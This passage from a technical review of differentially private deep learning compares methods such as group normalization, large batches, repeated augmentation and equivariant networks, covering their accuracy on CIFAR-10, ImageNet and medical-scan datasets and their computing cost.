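At step t, the running average of the weights keeps a share of (1+t)/(10+t) of its old value, up to a preset maximum, and takes the rest from the current weights. Near the end of a run of 2,468 steps, this share is 0.996, so the average covers roughly the last 275 steps. Averaging doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio of any step, and it removes only fluctuations that reverse within that window.

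### What each change added

De and colleagues added the changes one at a time to WRN-40-4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, re-tuning the learning rate and σ each time. They used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation.

| Training setup | Validation accuracy | Training accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization, batch of 256 | 50.8% | 51.2% | – |
| + group normalization | 66.3% | 67.9% | Raises g/C |
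| + batch of 4,096 | 70.0% | 73.4% | Raises B/σ |
| + weight standardization | 71.2% | 74.7% | Raises g/C |
| + 16 copies of each image | 78.4% | 79.4% | Raises g/C |
| + averaged weights | 79.7% | 81.5% | Smooths the final weights |

Group normalization and repeated augmentation account for 23 of the 29 points, and neither reduces the number of noisy coordinates. The gain from weight standardization is about the size of the variation between runs. Weight averaging also cut that variation from 0.9 points to 0.2.

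The order in which the changes are made affects how much of the improvement is attributed to each. Sander and colleagues' result on the position of normalization suggests that repeated augmentation could have helped much less in a network with a different layer order.

### Larger networks and more efficient ones

In 2020, small networks seemed better suited to private training. Papernot and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that larger networks generalized worse under privacy. They also pointed out that adding weights increases the norm of the noise and leaves each weight a smaller share of the clipped gradient.

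De and colleagues found the same without augmentation, but WRN-40-4 overtook WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 once they used 16 copies of each image. A single random copy was not enough, so the deeper network apparently needed the cleaner gradients that multiple copies produce. Their final test results exaggerate the benefit of depth, because WRN-40-4 was also trained with four times the batch size and twice as many copies per image. They also found that the best depth increases with ε.

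Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2023) instead used a smaller network in *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning*. Their equivariant convolutions apply each filter at every position and in several orientations, so the network doesn't need separate filters for the same edge at different angles. The best version uses four rotations and their mirror images. Their nine-layer network has 256,000 weights, about a thirty-fifth as many as WRN-40-4.

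The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, with De and colleagues' published results for comparison.

| ε | Equivariant network, 256,000 weights | WRN-40-4, 8.9 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 56.4% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% |

Hölzl and colleagues report a gain of 9 points at ε = 2 over their own rerun of WRN-40-4. That rerun scored 3 points below the published result, so the gain over the published figure is about 6 points. The small network also beat their reruns on harder tasks at ε = 8, with 48.4% against 40.8% on CIFAR-100 and 34.1% against 27.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

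Part of the advantage must come from having fewer weights, which shortens the noise vector. With σ = 5 and a batch of 8,192, the noise in one step is 0.31 times as long as the longest possible averaged gradient, compared with 1.7 times for WRN-40-4. But the number of weights can't be the main reason. When Hölzl and colleagues narrowed an ordinary nine-layer network, its accuracy barely rose. When they changed the set of orientations while keeping between 238,000 and 309,000 weights, accuracy at ε = 2 ranged from 71.9% for the best set to 45.7% for a network designed to handle every angle. That design restricts the filters so much that the network isn't expressive enough.

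The two findings are compatible because accuracy doesn't depend on the number of weights alone. De and colleagues made a larger network worthwhile by improving its gradients, while Hölzl and colleagues designed a network in which each weight contributes more. At ε = 8 the two approaches reach about the same accuracy, even though the noise vector in one is more than five times as long. At small ε, the network with fewer, more useful weights is more accurate. Just adding weights to an equivariant network didn't help, since a 40-layer version reached only 28.1% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet.

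### Predicting large runs from small ones

Tuning these methods on a large dataset takes a lot of compute, because each trial needs a huge batch. Sander and colleagues found a way to tune with small batches. They keep the number of steps and the ratio σ/B fixed, so the noise vector in each step has the same length, σC√d/B, whatever the batch size. Only the number of images averaged into each gradient changes.

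For example, they imitated an ImageNet run with a batch of 16,384 and σ = 2.5 by using a batch of 128 and σ = 0.02, which takes 1/128 of the computation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly depended on the batch size. On ImageNet, it fell slightly and steadily with each doubling of the batch size, so they could fit a line to a few small-batch runs and extend it to the full batch size.

In rehearsal, a better learning rate, a shorter averaging window for the weights and eight mildly altered copies of each image together added 5.2 points. In the full run, they added 5.9 points over a reproduction of De and colleagues' result. According to the formula for κ, doubling the batch size and taking a quarter of the steps leaves ε almost unchanged. In rehearsal, this change added 1.3 points. In the full run, it added 3.1, bringing accuracy to 39.2%, and halved the number of images processed.

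Rehearsals also made it practical to compare architectures. NF-ResNet-50 did best, ordinary ResNets came next and vision transformers did worst. Transformers have no built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in an image, so they have to learn it in the limited number of noisy steps that private training allows.

A rehearsal with σ = 0.02 on a hospital's own scans has almost no privacy protection, and the settings chosen from it could leak information that isn't counted in the final ε. Sander and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest rehearsing on a similar public dataset. For chest X-rays, that could be CheXpert.

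### The same changes on medical scans

Mokhtari and colleagues tried the same sequence of changes as De and colleagues on CheXpert, EyePACS and CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, keeping a change only if it helped. The table gives each change's gain or loss relative to the best setup so far, in AUC points for CheXpert and EyePACS and accuracy points for CIFAR-10. The Mokhtari columns are for a small convolutional network on ScatterNet features.

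| Change | WRN-40-4, CIFAR-10 | ScatterNet, CIFAR-10 | ScatterNet, CheXpert | ScatterNet, EyePACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | +15.5 | +13.1 | +1.8 | +9.3 |
| Larger batch | +3.7 | −1.8 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Weight standardization | +1.2 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Repeated augmentation | +7.2 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Averaged weights | +1.3 | −1.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Only normalization clearly helped everywhere, though the best kind varied. On EyePACS, normalizing each channel by its average over the whole dataset gave 66.4, compared with 63.7 for the best group normalization. Many of the other differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

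Mokhtari and colleagues conclude that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. Their results support a narrower claim, because most of the gains also disappeared on CIFAR-10 when they used ScatterNet features. On that dataset, repeated augmentation added 7.2 points to De and colleagues' Wide ResNet but only 0.2 to the ScatterNet model. Shifted copies probably help the ScatterNet model less because small shifts hardly change its features. Mokhtari and colleagues also used at most 8 copies instead of 16.

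The result for large batches has a simpler explanation, which is that Mokhtari and colleagues fixed training at 20 passes through the data. On EyePACS, a batch of 4,096 therefore left only about 170 steps, compared with nearly 700 for a batch of 1,024. CheXpert has over six times as many images, so it still got about 1,100 steps with the larger batch. The larger batch did much more harm with one set of pretrained features, lowering the EyePACS score from 73.0 to 68.5. When they allowed more passes on EyePACS, larger batches did help the ScatterNet model. Mokhtari and colleagues also used a default learning rate throughout, whereas De and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of steps separately for each batch size.

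It is harder to explain why augmentation generally helped the models with pretrained features on CheXpert but not on EyePACS. Random crops might remove small signs of retinal damage near the edge of the image, but no experiment tested this. To test the methods directly, researchers could apply them in the same sequence to a Wide ResNet trained from scratch on the scans, with as much tuning as De and colleagues did on CIFAR-10.

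### The computing cost

Computing a separate gradient for every image takes extra time and memory. De and colleagues found that a DP-SGD step for NF-ResNet-50 with a batch of 1,024 was about nine times slower than an ordinary step. For WRN-40-4, storing the gradients of all 16,384 images in a batch at once would take nearly 600 GB, so their program processes the batch in small parts and adds up the clipped gradients.

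Large batches and repeated copies of each image multiply the computation needed for training. The WRN-40-4 run at ε = 8 passed through CIFAR-10 about 655 times with 32 copies of each image, which required roughly 21,000 gradient computations per image. Hölzl and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor to reproduce it. Their equivariant network used four copies per image and took 6 hours.

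According to Sander and colleagues, reproducing De and colleagues' ImageNet run takes four days on 32 graphics processors, while the same machines could train a good non-private network in a few hours. Hudişteanu and colleagues trained their smaller network for 8.5 days on eight newer processors, or 68 processor-days instead of 128. They also avoided most of the usual tuning runs by using the Adam optimizer's standard settings and a fixed clipping threshold of 1.
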